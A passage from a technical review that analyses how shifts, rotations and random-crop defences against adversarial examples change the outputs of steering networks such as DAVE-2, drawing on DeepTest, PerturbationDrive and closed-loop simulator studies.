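| 10-pixel shift | Car points 3.3° away from the road | 30° |
| 2° in-plane rotation | Lane is 5 to 13 cm to one side | 2.5° to 6° |
| 10° in-plane rotation | Lane is 25 to 66 cm to one side | 13° to 34° |
| Centred crop to 90%, then enlarged, on a 200 m bend | Bend has a radius of 162 m | 3° |

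If the network recognised the tilt as roll, it would leave the steering almost unchanged, since a car that leans to one side still points along the road. The error also depends on the centre of rotation. DAVE-2 receives a strip of the image from below the horizon. If the picture turns about a point 40 pixels below the horizon, a 10-degree rotation moves the target point in the opposite direction, and the 13 degrees become about 8 degrees the other way. An experiment that reports only "rotation by 10 degrees" therefore omits the centre of rotation, which can reverse the sign of the error.

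### Training teaches the network to respond

Steering networks respond to shifted views because their designers train them to. Recordings of a competent driver show the road almost entirely from the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on them never learns to return there after drifting. Pomerleau rejected the idea of having the driver swerve during training as impractical and dangerous in traffic. Instead, he shifted and rotated the recorded images and changed the steering command for each one.

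His rule for the new command was pure pursuit. If the altered image shows the car displaced sideways by s and turned by an angle θ, the new turning radius is

r = (l² + d²) / (2d), with d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l · tan θ)

where l is the look-ahead distance and d is the distance by which the car would miss the target if it drove straight on from its simulated position. The term d_p is the same distance for the original position, and it is zero on a straight road. For a turn of 3.3 degrees and a look-ahead of 10 metres, the formula gives a radius of 87 metres, the same as in the example above. A network that had learned ALVINN's training labels perfectly would therefore respond to the 10-pixel shift with the full 30 degrees.

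Bojarski and colleagues did much the same for DAVE-2. Cameras to the left and right of the central one recorded two off-centre views, and software generated the views in between and all the rotated ones. Since the software had no 3D model of the scene, it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorted cars, poles and trees. The team drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. They then changed each label to a steering command that would return the car to the desired position and direction within two seconds.

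Nvidia's rotations turn the car away from the direction of the road, which moves the image mainly sideways without tilting it. A rotation defence instead rotates the image in its own plane. The corrected labels are therefore good evidence that DAVE-2 should respond to a shift or an off-centre crop, but little evidence of how it should respond to a rotation defence. DAVE-2's training gives Deng and colleagues' claim about rotation less support than the shared use of the word "rotation" suggests.

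Later models that predict waypoints learn the same response. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) mounted a second camera on a car in the CARLA driving simulator, then randomly shifted it by up to 1 metre and turned it by up to 5 degrees to the left or right. They used its picture in half of the training examples and recalculated the waypoints as seen from the moved camera. The waypoints stayed in the middle of the lane, so a model that predicts them correctly from an off-centre view steers the car back to the middle. In the illustrative camera above, 5 degrees corresponds to 15 pixels, so the 10-pixel shift would be within the range that such a model learns to correct.

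In towns that the model had not seen, this training cut collisions with poles and other fixed objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. The overall driving score rose from 43 to 49, but this gain is less convincing because scores varied by 6 to 8 points between repeated training runs. According to Jaeger and colleagues, such training was common in early driving models, but later designers neglected it, partly because it is harder to implement with waypoints. Jaeger and colleagues' models could recover without it because they also received target points from a map, about 30 metres apart, and had learned to steer towards the nearest one. A shifted picture may affect such a model less than it affects DAVE-2, which uses only the camera, but the researchers did not test this.

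Designers of classifiers also train on random crops, but they keep the label the same. The two kinds of training have opposite aims. If T is a shift of the picture, a classifier h should be invariant,

h(Tx) = h(x)

whereas a steering network f should be equivariant, which means that its output changes in a definite way when the picture does:

f(Tx) = f(x) + c(T)

For a small sideways shift of k pixels, pure pursuit gives c ≈ 2k / (f_c · l_d) in DAVE-2's units, where f_c is the focal length in pixels. In the example, this is about 0.0012 per pixel. Invariance to shifts would be a serious fault in a steering network, because the car would not correct its course when it began to point away from the road.

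Even a steering network should be nearly invariant to roll. Aarya trained a second network to compensate for tilted pictures, using the driving model's output on the level picture as the target for the tilted one. This target makes sense when a pothole tilts the camera, because the road still leads the same way, but it would be wrong if the car had turned.

### Two parts of the error

When someone transforms the picture and the car has not moved, the correct command is still the one for the original picture x. Let f* be the ideal driver's command for whatever a picture shows. The total error then splits into two parts:

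f(Tx) − f*(x) = [f*(Tx) − f*(x)] + [f(Tx) − f*(Tx)]

The first bracket is the correct response to an image that misrepresents the car's view of the road. Even a perfect network would produce it, and the geometry determines its size. The second bracket is the network's error on the image it received.

The two parts can cancel. Suppose the road is straight and the correct response to the shifted picture is 30 degrees at the steering wheel. A network that outputs 26 degrees has a total error of 26, with 30 from the false view and −4 from the network's own error. A model that always outputs "straight ahead" has a total error of zero, because its own error of −30 cancels the 30 from the false view.

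A defender who shifts the picture on purpose knows the size of the shift and could, in principle, subtract the steering change it should produce. The network's own error is harder to remove because it varies from picture to picture. For some transformations, the two are also hard to separate. No real position of the car produces a picture with a black stripe down one side, so it is unclear how the ideal driver should respond to such a picture.

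### Why networks also misread the altered picture

The network's own failure comes partly from how it shrinks the picture. A layer with a stride of 2 applies its filters only at every second position. If a pattern alternates between black and white columns, each one pixel wide, keeping every second column gives either all black or all white, and moving the pattern by one pixel switches from one to the other. In this effect, called aliasing, detail too fine for the sampling grid turns into a false, coarser pattern. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a pattern faithfully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail.

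Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, argue that standard networks do not follow this rule. They give the example of a filter that responds only when some part of an object is exactly at its centre. With a stride of 2, the filter detects the part on even-numbered pixels but misses it on odd-numbered ones. The shrinkage multiplies over several such layers. The classifier InceptionResNetV2 shrinks the picture by a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Richard Zhang found in 2019 that classifiers behave consistently when the shift is an exact multiple of this factor.

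DAVE-2 has three layers with a stride of 2, so it downsamples the image by a factor of 8. A shift of 8 pixels moves the pattern in its last convolutional layer by one whole cell, apart from effects at the edges, and the fully connected layers can use that movement to steer. A shift of 3 pixels is only part of a cell and may change the pattern itself. The steering response may therefore be uneven instead of rising smoothly with the shift. Distant lane markings seem especially likely to be affected, since a line 12 centimetres wide is only about one pixel wide at 20 metres in the illustrative camera. This is an inference from the design, because Azulay and Weiss tested only classifiers.

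One study tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each photograph by a single pixel in four ways. In one test, a random square was cut out, resized to the network's input size, and then moved by one pixel. This changed the predicted label for 5% to 14% of the images. In another, the photograph was shrunk, placed on a black background and moved by one pixel, which changed the label for 11% to 29%. The study did not search for the most harmful shift, whereas an attacker would.

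They also measured how much the probability of the top class changed, which is more relevant to a steering model. The average change was between 0.03 and 0.09. Changes of this size usually don't alter a classifier's predicted class, because the top class leads the others by a larger margin. The steering model that Deng and colleagues built from VGG16, one of the networks they tested, has no such margin.

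The black background roughly doubled or tripled the number of changed labels, but part of the increase may have come from the objects being smaller in that test. ALVINN provides more direct evidence that borders matter in steering. Shifting a road image leaves a gap at one side, and Pomerleau at first filled it by copying the nearest visible piece of ground, which smeared the lane line sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear and performed poorly on real pictures, which had none. When Pomerleau instead extended the lines along the direction of the road, the average steering error on 100 real test images fell by 37%. A defence could cause the reverse problem by adding a border that the network mistakes for the side of a road.

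The steering angle may also change because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Azulay and Weiss distinguish a fully invariant system, which gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from a partially invariant one, which does so only for patterns similar to those it was trained on. Training on shifted images produces only partial invariance, which they attribute to biases in the photographs people collect. Driving data probably has a stronger bias, because a camera fixed behind the windscreen keeps the horizon level and at nearly the same height in every frame. Neither DAVE-2's training images nor those of Jaeger and colleagues include deliberate in-plane rotations, so networks trained on them have hardly ever seen a tilted horizon and have had little chance to learn to ignore the tilt.

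Azulay and Weiss considered two remedies, smoothing the network's internal maps to prevent aliasing and training on more varied shifts, and judged both partial at best. Much larger models and training sets have not solved the problem either. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two general-purpose image models trained on very large image collections. They imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other. They then used the model's internal description of the picture to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class, and checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the match.

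| Model | Different image retrieved after the worst 1-pixel shift | Different label after the worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% |

The retrieval test is strict because two of the 1,300 images may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change can then swap their ranking. Even so, the internal description changed far more often than the label did. A steering angle computed from that description might also change, though perhaps only slightly.

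For classifiers, Shifman and Weiss propose scoring every possible crop of a picture by its content and passing only the highest-scoring one to the network. When the picture shifts by a pixel, the same piece of the scene usually scores highest, so the network receives the same input as before. This reduced the share of changed results to about 5% and lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point. In a car, the method would remove information that the network needs. If the car turned slightly away from the road, the method would tend to select the same piece of road as before, and the network could not detect the turn.

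## How large are the measured errors, and do they take the car out of its lane?

Software-testing researchers have measured these errors since 2017, to find out whether steering networks cope with rain, glare or a misaligned camera rather than to study attacks or defences. They altered road images to imitate these conditions. Some compared the network's predictions on single images. Others had the network steer a simulated car using the altered images, which takes more work but shows whether the car stays in its lane.

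### What DeepTest counts as an error

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's steering contest. Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive frames, Chauffeur combines features from the last 100 frames, and Epoch uses one frame at a time. The testing tool, also called DeepTest, alters images in seven simple ways and also adds artificial rain and fog. It searches through combinations of the simple changes and keeps those that activate neurons that earlier images had left inactive.

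Nobody can look up the correct steering angle for an altered image, so Tian and colleagues assumed that it should stay close to the human driver's angle for the original. The tool reports an error when

(θ̂ − θₜ)² > λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the human's angle, θₜ is the network's prediction for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. For the seven simple transformations, they also discarded every setting, such as a particular rotation angle, that changed the network's mean squared error by more than 0.03. With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors:

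| Change to the image | Settings | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes | 21 | 35 | – |
| Enlargement | 1.5 to 6 times | – | 10 | – |
| Shear | factor of 0.1 to 1 | – | – | 23 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees | – | 13 | – |
| Blur | filters 3 to 9 pixels wide | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 levels added | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 1.2 to 3 | 31 | 12 | – |
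| Rain | artificial effect | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | artificial effect | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations found by search | mixed | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Almost two-thirds of the errors came from Rambo in fog, so the total is weak evidence about steering networks in general. The total also depends on the two limits. The simple transformations account for 330 errors in the table, but with other values of λ and of the 0.03 limit the count ranged from 0 to 29,649.

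The tolerance is hard to express in degrees. Tian and colleagues list mean squared errors (MSE) of 0.05 to 0.10 for the three networks, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If those were really MSEs, all three networks would be worse than a model that always predicts "straight ahead", which has an MSE of 0.043. The figures are almost certainly root mean square errors (RMSE). Deng and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.096 for Epoch, and *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) quotes a contest RMSE of 0.058 for Chauffeur, which the DeepTest paper lists as an MSE of 0.06. If the tool squared the figures correctly, a prediction could be off by 2.8 to 5.6 degrees, depending on the network, before it counted as an error. If the tool used them as labelled, the tolerance was 12.5 to 17.7 degrees.

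The scale of the recorded steering values is uncertain. Tian and colleagues interpreted them as front-wheel angles, with a maximum of 25 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted this interpretation but could not find the units stated anywhere else.

Shifts, enlargements, shears and rotations account for only 102 of the reported errors, but these are the errors most open to dispute. Nvidia trained DAVE-2 to change its command when the picture shifts. A network that had learned this perfectly would exceed Epoch's tolerance of 5.6 degrees once the picture shifted by about 15% of its width, assuming the previous section's illustrative camera and a look-ahead of 10 metres. DeepTest would then report an error for the response the network was trained to give. Some of the 820 errors from the combination search may have the same cause, since that search can include geometric changes. The objection does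 not apply to blur, brightness, contrast, rain or fog, which leave the road in the same place in the picture.

Tian and colleagues meant their geometric changes to imitate other camera perspectives and moving objects. A defence alters the picture without moving the car, so DeepTest's rule is a reasonable way to measure the harm a defence does. But a network that breaks the rule was not necessarily badly trained.

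Tian and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that the correct output for an image rotated by 30 degrees is hard to define without knowing its contents. They introduced the 0.03 limit to exclude such cases, but it also excludes the settings that disturb steering most. The table lists no rotation errors for Rambo, which could mean that rotation has little effect on Rambo or that it has so large an effect that no setting passed the limit. The low total of 102 therefore does not show that geometric transformations are harmless.

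The authors also checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. For example, they considered Epoch's response to a shift of 50 pixels in each direction to be safe.

### Rain, fog and potholes

The results for rain and fog are easier to interpret because there is no doubt about which steering angle is correct. Epoch's average error in DeepTest was 0.10 on the original images, 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog. If these figures are also root mean square errors, fog raised the typical error from 2.5 to 4.5 degrees. Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch on some of the altered images, which reduced its error to 0.07 in rain and 0.10 in fog.

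Some images are much more fragile than others, which an average can hide, so Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) examined images one by one in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They tested DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur on pictures from Udacity's driving simulator and made many copies of each picture, half with heavy rain and half with fog. They judged each prediction by DeepTest's rule with λ = 3. They called an image "weak" if the network steered acceptably on fewer than 75% of the original and its copies combined.

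Of the images that Epoch handled correctly in clear weather, 45.8% were weak. The other two networks did better. Zhong and colleagues picked images at random as a baseline for another experiment, and 59% of those picks were weak for Epoch, 24% for DAVE-2 and 18% for Chauffeur. These shares are rough estimates for each network, and they include images that the network got wrong even without added weather.

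The other experiment trained a detector to spot weak images using the steering network's internal features. The detector scored 0.79 for Epoch and 0.58 on average, where 1 is perfect. These scores don't measure steering error. Zhong and colleagues also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, but only in tests of classifiers, where they could assume that the label stays the same. Their steering tests used only rain and fog.

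Aarya's pothole study deals with small rotations but does not show how much harm they do. It used dash-cam images published by Audi and Honda and a steering network from Nvidia. After 50 rounds of training, the network that compensates for the tilt had reduced the mean squared error to about 2.3%. Aarya does not say what the percentage refers to, and the text gives no error for the steering network without compensation. If 2.3% means 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, the remaining error is typically about 0.15, which is larger than the contest networks' ordinary errors on level images.

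### From an angle error to a position on the road

None of these figures shows where the car ends up. A simple way to estimate this is the bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel in the middle and assumes that the tyres do not slip. If the front wheel is at an angle δ, the car's heading changes at a rate of

v · tan δ / L

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. After a time t, a constant error of δ has moved the car sideways by approximately

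y = v² · tan δ · t² / (2L)

If a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with its front wheels 1 degree off, after one second it has moved 1.25 metres sideways and points 7 degrees away from the direction of the road. A car 1.78 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.86 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after 0.83 seconds.

An error of this size is not unusual. On Udacity's real road images, Ul Haq and colleagues measured mean absolute errors of 0.034 for a contest network called Autumn and 0.055 for Chauffeur, which correspond to 0.9 and 1.4 degrees. If these errors were always in the same direction and nothing corrected them, either network would steer a car out of its lane within a second at this speed.

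A wrong angle in a single frame matters much less. If the network makes 20 predictions per second, each command lasts 50 milliseconds. In that time, an error of 1 degree moves the car sideways by 3 millimetres and turns it by 0.36 degrees. The turn matters more because, if nothing corrects it, the car drifts another 12 centimetres sideways every second.

What matters most is whether the error keeps the same direction over many frames. A constant error, or bias, adds up because every frame turns the car further the same way, while jitter changes from frame to frame and partly cancels out. The table compares errors of the same size under the conditions above, assuming nothing corrects the car's course.

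| Error at the front wheels | Sideways movement after one second |
|---|---|
| 1 degree in every frame | 1.25 m |
| Random in every frame, typically 1 degree | typically 0.32 m |
| Alternately +1 and −1 degree | about 0.06 m |
| 1 degree in the first frame only | 0.12 m |

Over N frames, random errors typically move the car 2/√(3N) times as far as a constant error of the same size. That is 26% as far after one second and 13% after four. The formula assumes that each frame's error is independent of the one before. Consecutive road images look similar, so real errors probably cancel less than this.

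A real steering network also sees that the car has drifted and steers back. For a constant error, this means that the drift eventually stops, but the car does not return to the middle of the lane. It settles where the network's correction exactly offsets the error. If the network steers by pure pursuit with a look-ahead distance l_d, this happens on a straight road at a sideways distance of

s = tan δ · l_d² / (2L)

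With a look-ahead of 10 metres, an error of 1 degree at the front wheels leaves the car 0.31 metres off centre. With a look-ahead of 40 metres, the distance covered in two seconds at 20 m/s, the formula gives 5 metres, so the car leaves the lane. An error of 1 degree at the steering wheel is about a sixteenth of a degree at the front wheels, and would leave the car 0.31 metres off centre with the 40-metre look-ahead.

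If every frame is shifted by the same 10 pixels, as in the previous section, the car appears to point 3.3 degrees away from the road. The network steers until the target point appears straight ahead again, which leaves the car l_d · sin 3.3° off centre, where l_d is the look-ahead distance. That is 0.58 metres for a look-ahead of 10 metres and 2.3 metres for one of 40. The car crosses the line if the look-ahead is longer than about 15 metres. A shift that changes at random from frame to frame would push the car both ways and do less harm.

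Potholes fall at the mild end of this range. At 20 m/s, a wheel crosses a one-metre hole in 50 milliseconds, so the tilt affects roughly one frame unless the car keeps rocking. With a 10-metre look-ahead, a 2-degree tilt changes the angle of the front wheels by less than 0.4 degrees, which moves the car about a millimetre in one frame. A defence that rotated every picture by 2 degrees in the same direction would cause the same error in every frame, and the car would settle to one side of the lane.

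### Do errors on recorded images predict lane departures?

In an open-loop test, the network predicts angles for existing images, and its predictions do not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, its predictions drive the car, usually in a simulator, so each error changes what the camera sees next. Ul Haq and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 randomly generated scenarios, which included rain, snow and fog. They did not transform the images.

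A network passed the open-loop test if its mean absolute error was below 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of the lane.

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed open-loop, failed closed-loop | 22 | 17 |
| Failed open-loop, passed closed-loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

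The two tests disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and the open-loop test was more favourable each time. Autumn passed the open-loop test in 26 scenarios but kept the car safely in its lane in only 4 of them. In one scenario, every prediction was less than 1 degree off, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating, which fits the bicycle model.

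Part of the disagreement comes from the error limit chosen as the pass mark. At 20 m/s, a constant error of 2.5 degrees takes the car to the edge of its lane in about half a second, so a mean error just under this limit does not show that the car drives safely. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a stricter limit of 0.05 changes the numbers, but many disagreements remain in the same direction.

In the table, every large open-loop error also coincides with a lane departure. For Autumn, this is weak evidence that such errors lead to departures, because Autumn failed 46 of the 50 closed-loop tests. If the two kinds of test were unrelated, all 24 open-loop failures would still coincide with closed-loop failures about once in 15 such experiments. For Chauffeur, which failed 41 closed-loop tests, this would happen only about once in 800. But Chauffeur was also less accurate on simulated images than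 on comparable real ones, so the simulator may have caused some of its failures.

In a longer study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined whether open-loop tests could at least show which closed-loop tests are unnecessary. They added a third contest network, Komanda, and collected results from more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. They looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the two tests could be expected to agree, but found none with a probability of agreement above 71%. They concluded that open-loop results cannot reduce the amount of closed-loop testing needed in practice.

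In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) also consider open-loop tests inadequate for finding failures of the whole driving system. As evidence, they cite both studies by Ul Haq and colleagues and a later replication by Stocco and two co-workers.

### Driving on altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with 32 kinds of image alteration, selected from 38 they had collected from the literature. Their software, PerturbationDrive, applied one alteration at a time to every frame while a version of DAVE-2 drove. They tested each alteration at five intensities on each of ten roads, making 50 drives per alteration. Unlike Nvidia's original, this version of DAVE-2 had three convolutional and five fully connected layers and controlled the throttle as well as the steering.

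They trained and tested it in Udacity's simulator and in one for Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale model car. Without alterations, it completed every road in both simulators. A drive failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds. The table shows some of the results.

| Alteration | Udacity: completed | Left lane / too slow | Donkey Car: completed | Left lane / too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
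| Shift | 20% | 29 / 11 | 64% | 18 / 0 |
| Change of scale | 70% | 5 / 10 | 46% | 15 / 12 |
| Gaussian blur | 94% | 3 / 0 | 94% | 3 / 0 |
| Motion blur | 84% | 0 / 8 | 94% | 3 / 0 |
| JPEG artefacts | 66% | 1 / 16 | 98% | 1 / 0 |
| Fewer colour levels | 82% | 4 / 5 | 86% | 7 / 0 |
| Snow | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% | 2 / 0 |

A closed-loop test avoids the dispute over DeepTest's rule because it checks whether the car stays in its lane, so nobody has to decide which angle is correct for a shifted picture. With shifted pictures, the car left its lane in 29 of 50 drives in one simulator and 18 of 50 in the other, compared with 3 of 50 in each with Gaussian blur. One would expect this if a constant shift makes the car settle to one side.

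Filtering transformations can also be harmful. JPEG artefacts reduced the completion rate in the Udacity simulator to 66%, but nearly all the failures were drives that took too long, and the car left its lane only once. Swapping or inverting the colour channels moves no pixels, but it reduced the completion rate there to 24%, which made it almost as harmful as a shift.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured driving jitter, the rate at which the car's distance from the middle of the lane changes, relative to the lane's width. In the Udacity simulator it was 2.8% on unaltered images. Motion blur raised it to 46%, but the car never left its lane. Snow raised it to only 13.8%, but the car left its lane in 35 of 50 drives. This fits the idea that a steady error is more dangerous than an unsteady one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the jitter figures include only completed drives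 and so exclude those where the car left its lane early.

Further training on altered images produced a similar trade-off, with fewer lane departures but more jitter. On 15 new roads in the Udacity simulator, it raised the completion rate from 64% to 78% in clear weather and from 14% to 57% in fog. Jitter in clear weather rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

The two simulators often disagree, especially on snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the cars move: the Udacity simulator models wheel friction, while the Donkey Car simulator calculates the car's position directly from the commands. But they also trained a separate network for each simulator, so differences between the networks may contribute. A result from one network in one simulator is therefore weak evidence about how any other car would behave.

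The strength of the alterations is also hard to compare with that of a defence. Lambertenghi and colleagues set the highest intensity by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene, and they do not give the shifts in pixels. Their scale has no common measure for a severe shift and a severe blur. A defence that moves the picture by a few pixels might match the lowest level or be weaker still.

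*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the software and a more careful way of setting this limit. Three people independently raised the strength of each alteration until they could no longer tell how to drive, then agreed on a maximum just below that point. The new version also works with the CARLA simulator and adds effects that develop over time, such as raindrops that slide down the lens. To rank the alterations by the damage they do, the developers ran DAVE-2 in 2,450 scenarios, covering 49 alterations at five intensities on ten roads. An automated search uses this ranking to find combinations of roads and alterations that make the car fail.

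Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded rotation, along with shear, from their 2025 driving experiment because a large rotation can turn the road upside down and leave even a human unable to choose a command. They could have kept rotations of a few degrees, which leave the road easy to recognise. Their results therefore support the concern about transformations that move pixels, but only for shifts and changes of scale, not for the rotation that Deng and colleagues warned about.

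## What do random cropping, resizing and rotation do when used as a defence?

A shift that stays the same in every frame pulls a car steadily to one side of its lane. A random defence draws a new crop, size or angle for every image, so it can push the steering to the left about as often as to the right. Running the model on several random versions of each image reduces the effect further. Random transformations should therefore do less harm than constant ones of the same size, but only if their errors average out to zero, which they would not with some published defences.

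### Votes and averages

The defence applies a randomly drawn transformation to the image and runs the model on the result. It may repeat this with new draws and combine the outputs. Xie and colleagues use one draw per image, and Guo and colleagues use 30.

A defence can combine a classifier's outputs for several crops by majority vote or, as Guo and colleagues do, by averaging the class scores and choosing the highest. If 18 of 30 crops are classified as "penguin", 7 as "puffin" and 5 as "gull", the vote returns "penguin", just as it would if all 30 agreed. Voting can also raise accuracy. With two classes and independent errors, a classifier that is right on 60% of crops would be right on about 87% of images after a vote over 31 crops. The real gain is smaller because crops of one photograph overlap, so their errors are not independent.

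A steering model's outputs are numbers, and the usual way to combine them is to take the mean. The output for draw i can be written as

f(Tᵢx) = f(x) + b + eᵢ

where b is the bias, the average change that the transformation causes on this image, and eᵢ is the jitter, which averages zero over many draws. If the jitter has a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, the mean of N independent runs has a jitter of σ/√N. Sixteen runs cut it to a quarter. The bias stays the same however many runs the defence makes, so the output settles at f(x) + b instead of f(x).

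Classifiers can have a bias too. If a classifier picks the wrong class on most crops, using more crops only makes the wrong answer more certain. But a bias smaller than the correct class's margin over the other classes doesn't change the label.

The median is less affected than the mean by a few extreme outputs, but it is also biased, and it is noisier than the mean when the outputs are evenly spread. At a fork, some crops might produce "left" and others "right", so the mean could point between the two roads. The median would usually match one of them, but perhaps a different one in the next frame.

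### Jitter and bias in degrees

The illustrative camera from the earlier sections produces a picture 200 pixels wide. If a defence shifts the crop sideways by a random amount of up to 10 pixels in either direction, with all positions equally likely, the shift has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or 5.8 pixels. With a look-ahead of 10 metres, each pixel of shift corresponds to about 3 degrees at the steering wheel, so a single run has a jitter of about 17 degrees. Averaging 16 runs reduces it to about 4 degrees. With 15 runs, the jitter would be 4.5 degrees for the mean and 7.3 degrees for the median.

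These figures apply to a slow car. At 20 m/s, with a look-ahead of 40 metres, the same crops cause a jitter of 4.3 degrees at the steering wheel in a single run, or 0.27 degrees at the front wheels. In the bicycle model, with 20 predictions per second and no course correction, this jitter typically moves the car 9 centimetres sideways in one second. Passengers would probably notice the jitter long before the car reached the edge of its lane.

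If a rounding error places every crop 2 pixels too far to one side, averaging does not remove the shift, and a car steering by pure pursuit with the same look-ahead settles 46 centimetres off centre. A constant shift of 2 pixels is therefore worse for lane keeping than random shifts of up to 10 pixels.

### The published defences applied to a road

Guo and colleagues enlarge their 90-pixel crops about 2.5 times. Geometrically, this makes a bend look about 6 times as sharply curved, so a bend with a radius of 200 metres looks like one of 32 metres. Every crop has the same enlargement, so averaging the predictions from 30 crops does not correct the error. If the horizon runs across the middle of the picture, about one crop in six also contains nothing but sky. In classification, the other crops can outvote one that misses the object, but a steering model outputs an angle even for a crop of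 sky, and that angle is included in the mean.

Xie and colleagues' defence is milder. A network like DAVE-2 has fully connected layers that need a fixed input size, so an engineer would have to shrink the black-padded canvas back to the original picture's size. The picture is then always slightly too small, filling 95% of the width on average, which makes bends look about 10% gentler in every run. Its sideways position varies with a standard deviation of 5.7 canvas pixels, or 3.4 pixels in the illustrative camera.

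In *A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues combine all three kinds of change. Their stochastic affine transformation shifts the picture by up to 16% of its width and height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by up to 16%, with all values drawn at random. They chose these limits by testing 1,331 combinations on a classifier. They discarded those that gave an accuracy below 95% and looked among the rest for one that altered the picture strongly, because they expected larger changes to disrupt more attacks.

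With the defence, the Inception-v3 classifier still labelled 98 of 100 clean photographs correctly. The defence raised accuracy from 6% to 78% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 2% to 85% under the iterative gradient sign attack. Accuracy rose less under the one-step version of that attack, from 42% to 61%.

The largest of these shifts makes the car appear to point 10.5 degrees away from its lane. With a look-ahead of 10 metres, correcting this would require turning the steering wheel 93 degrees, compared with only 5 to 13 degrees for an image rotation of 4 degrees. Deng and colleagues singled out rotation when they warned against these defences, but in this defence the shift would cause a much larger steering error.

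The table shows what each defence would do to a network that responds exactly as pure pursuit with a 10-metre look-ahead requires. It includes only the jitter from sideways shifts.

| Defence | Jitter at the steering wheel, one run | Jitter, mean of 16 runs | Average effect on bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop moved by up to 10 pixels, not enlarged | 17° | 4° | none |
| Xie and colleagues | 10° | 2.6° | look 10% gentler |
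| Zeng and colleagues | 54° | 13° | look 1% sharper |

Zeng and colleagues' rescaling has almost no bias because it enlarges as often as it shrinks. A defence designed for steering could balance shifts in the same way, by pairing each shift with an equal shift in the opposite direction. If the network's response were proportional to the shift, the errors in each pair would cancel exactly. The remaining error would come from the picture's edges and from unevenness in the response, such as the aliasing described earlier.

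Smaller shifts would also reduce the jitter, but they might disrupt fewer attacks. Randomness itself gives only limited protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated Guo and colleagues' cropping by optimising the perturbation over many random draws (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018).

### Randomisation in openpilot's distance model

A search of the literature found no test of random cropping, resizing or rotation as a defence for a steering network. The nearest studies test other defences. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which covers systems that keep a car centred in its lane, evaluates five defences that do not move pixels, including JPEG compression. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of driving planners, tests colour changes, smoothing and random noise, none of which stopped its attack.

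The best available evidence concerns the distance to the car ahead, which is a continuous output like steering angle. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Supercombo, the neural network in comma.ai's openpilot, on recorded driving videos. They also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on photographs of stop signs.

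For the distance task, they altered only the part of each frame that showed the car ahead, using random Gaussian noise, the one-step gradient sign method and two stronger attacks, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack. Auto-PGD is an iterative gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates its perturbation from frame to frame as the car ahead moves. They measured the distance error against the model's prediction on the clean frame. For stop signs, they replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, which designs perturbations that could be printed and stuck on a sign.

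They base one of their defences, "randomization", on the work of Xie and colleagues and describe it as random resizing, padding or noise injection. They give no sizes and do not mention combining several runs. Nothing in their description suggests that the attacks took the defence into account. The table gives the average distance error in metres without and with randomisation. A positive error means the car ahead seemed farther away than it was. The last column is a detection score (mAP50) that counts a stop sign as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half.

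| Attack | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
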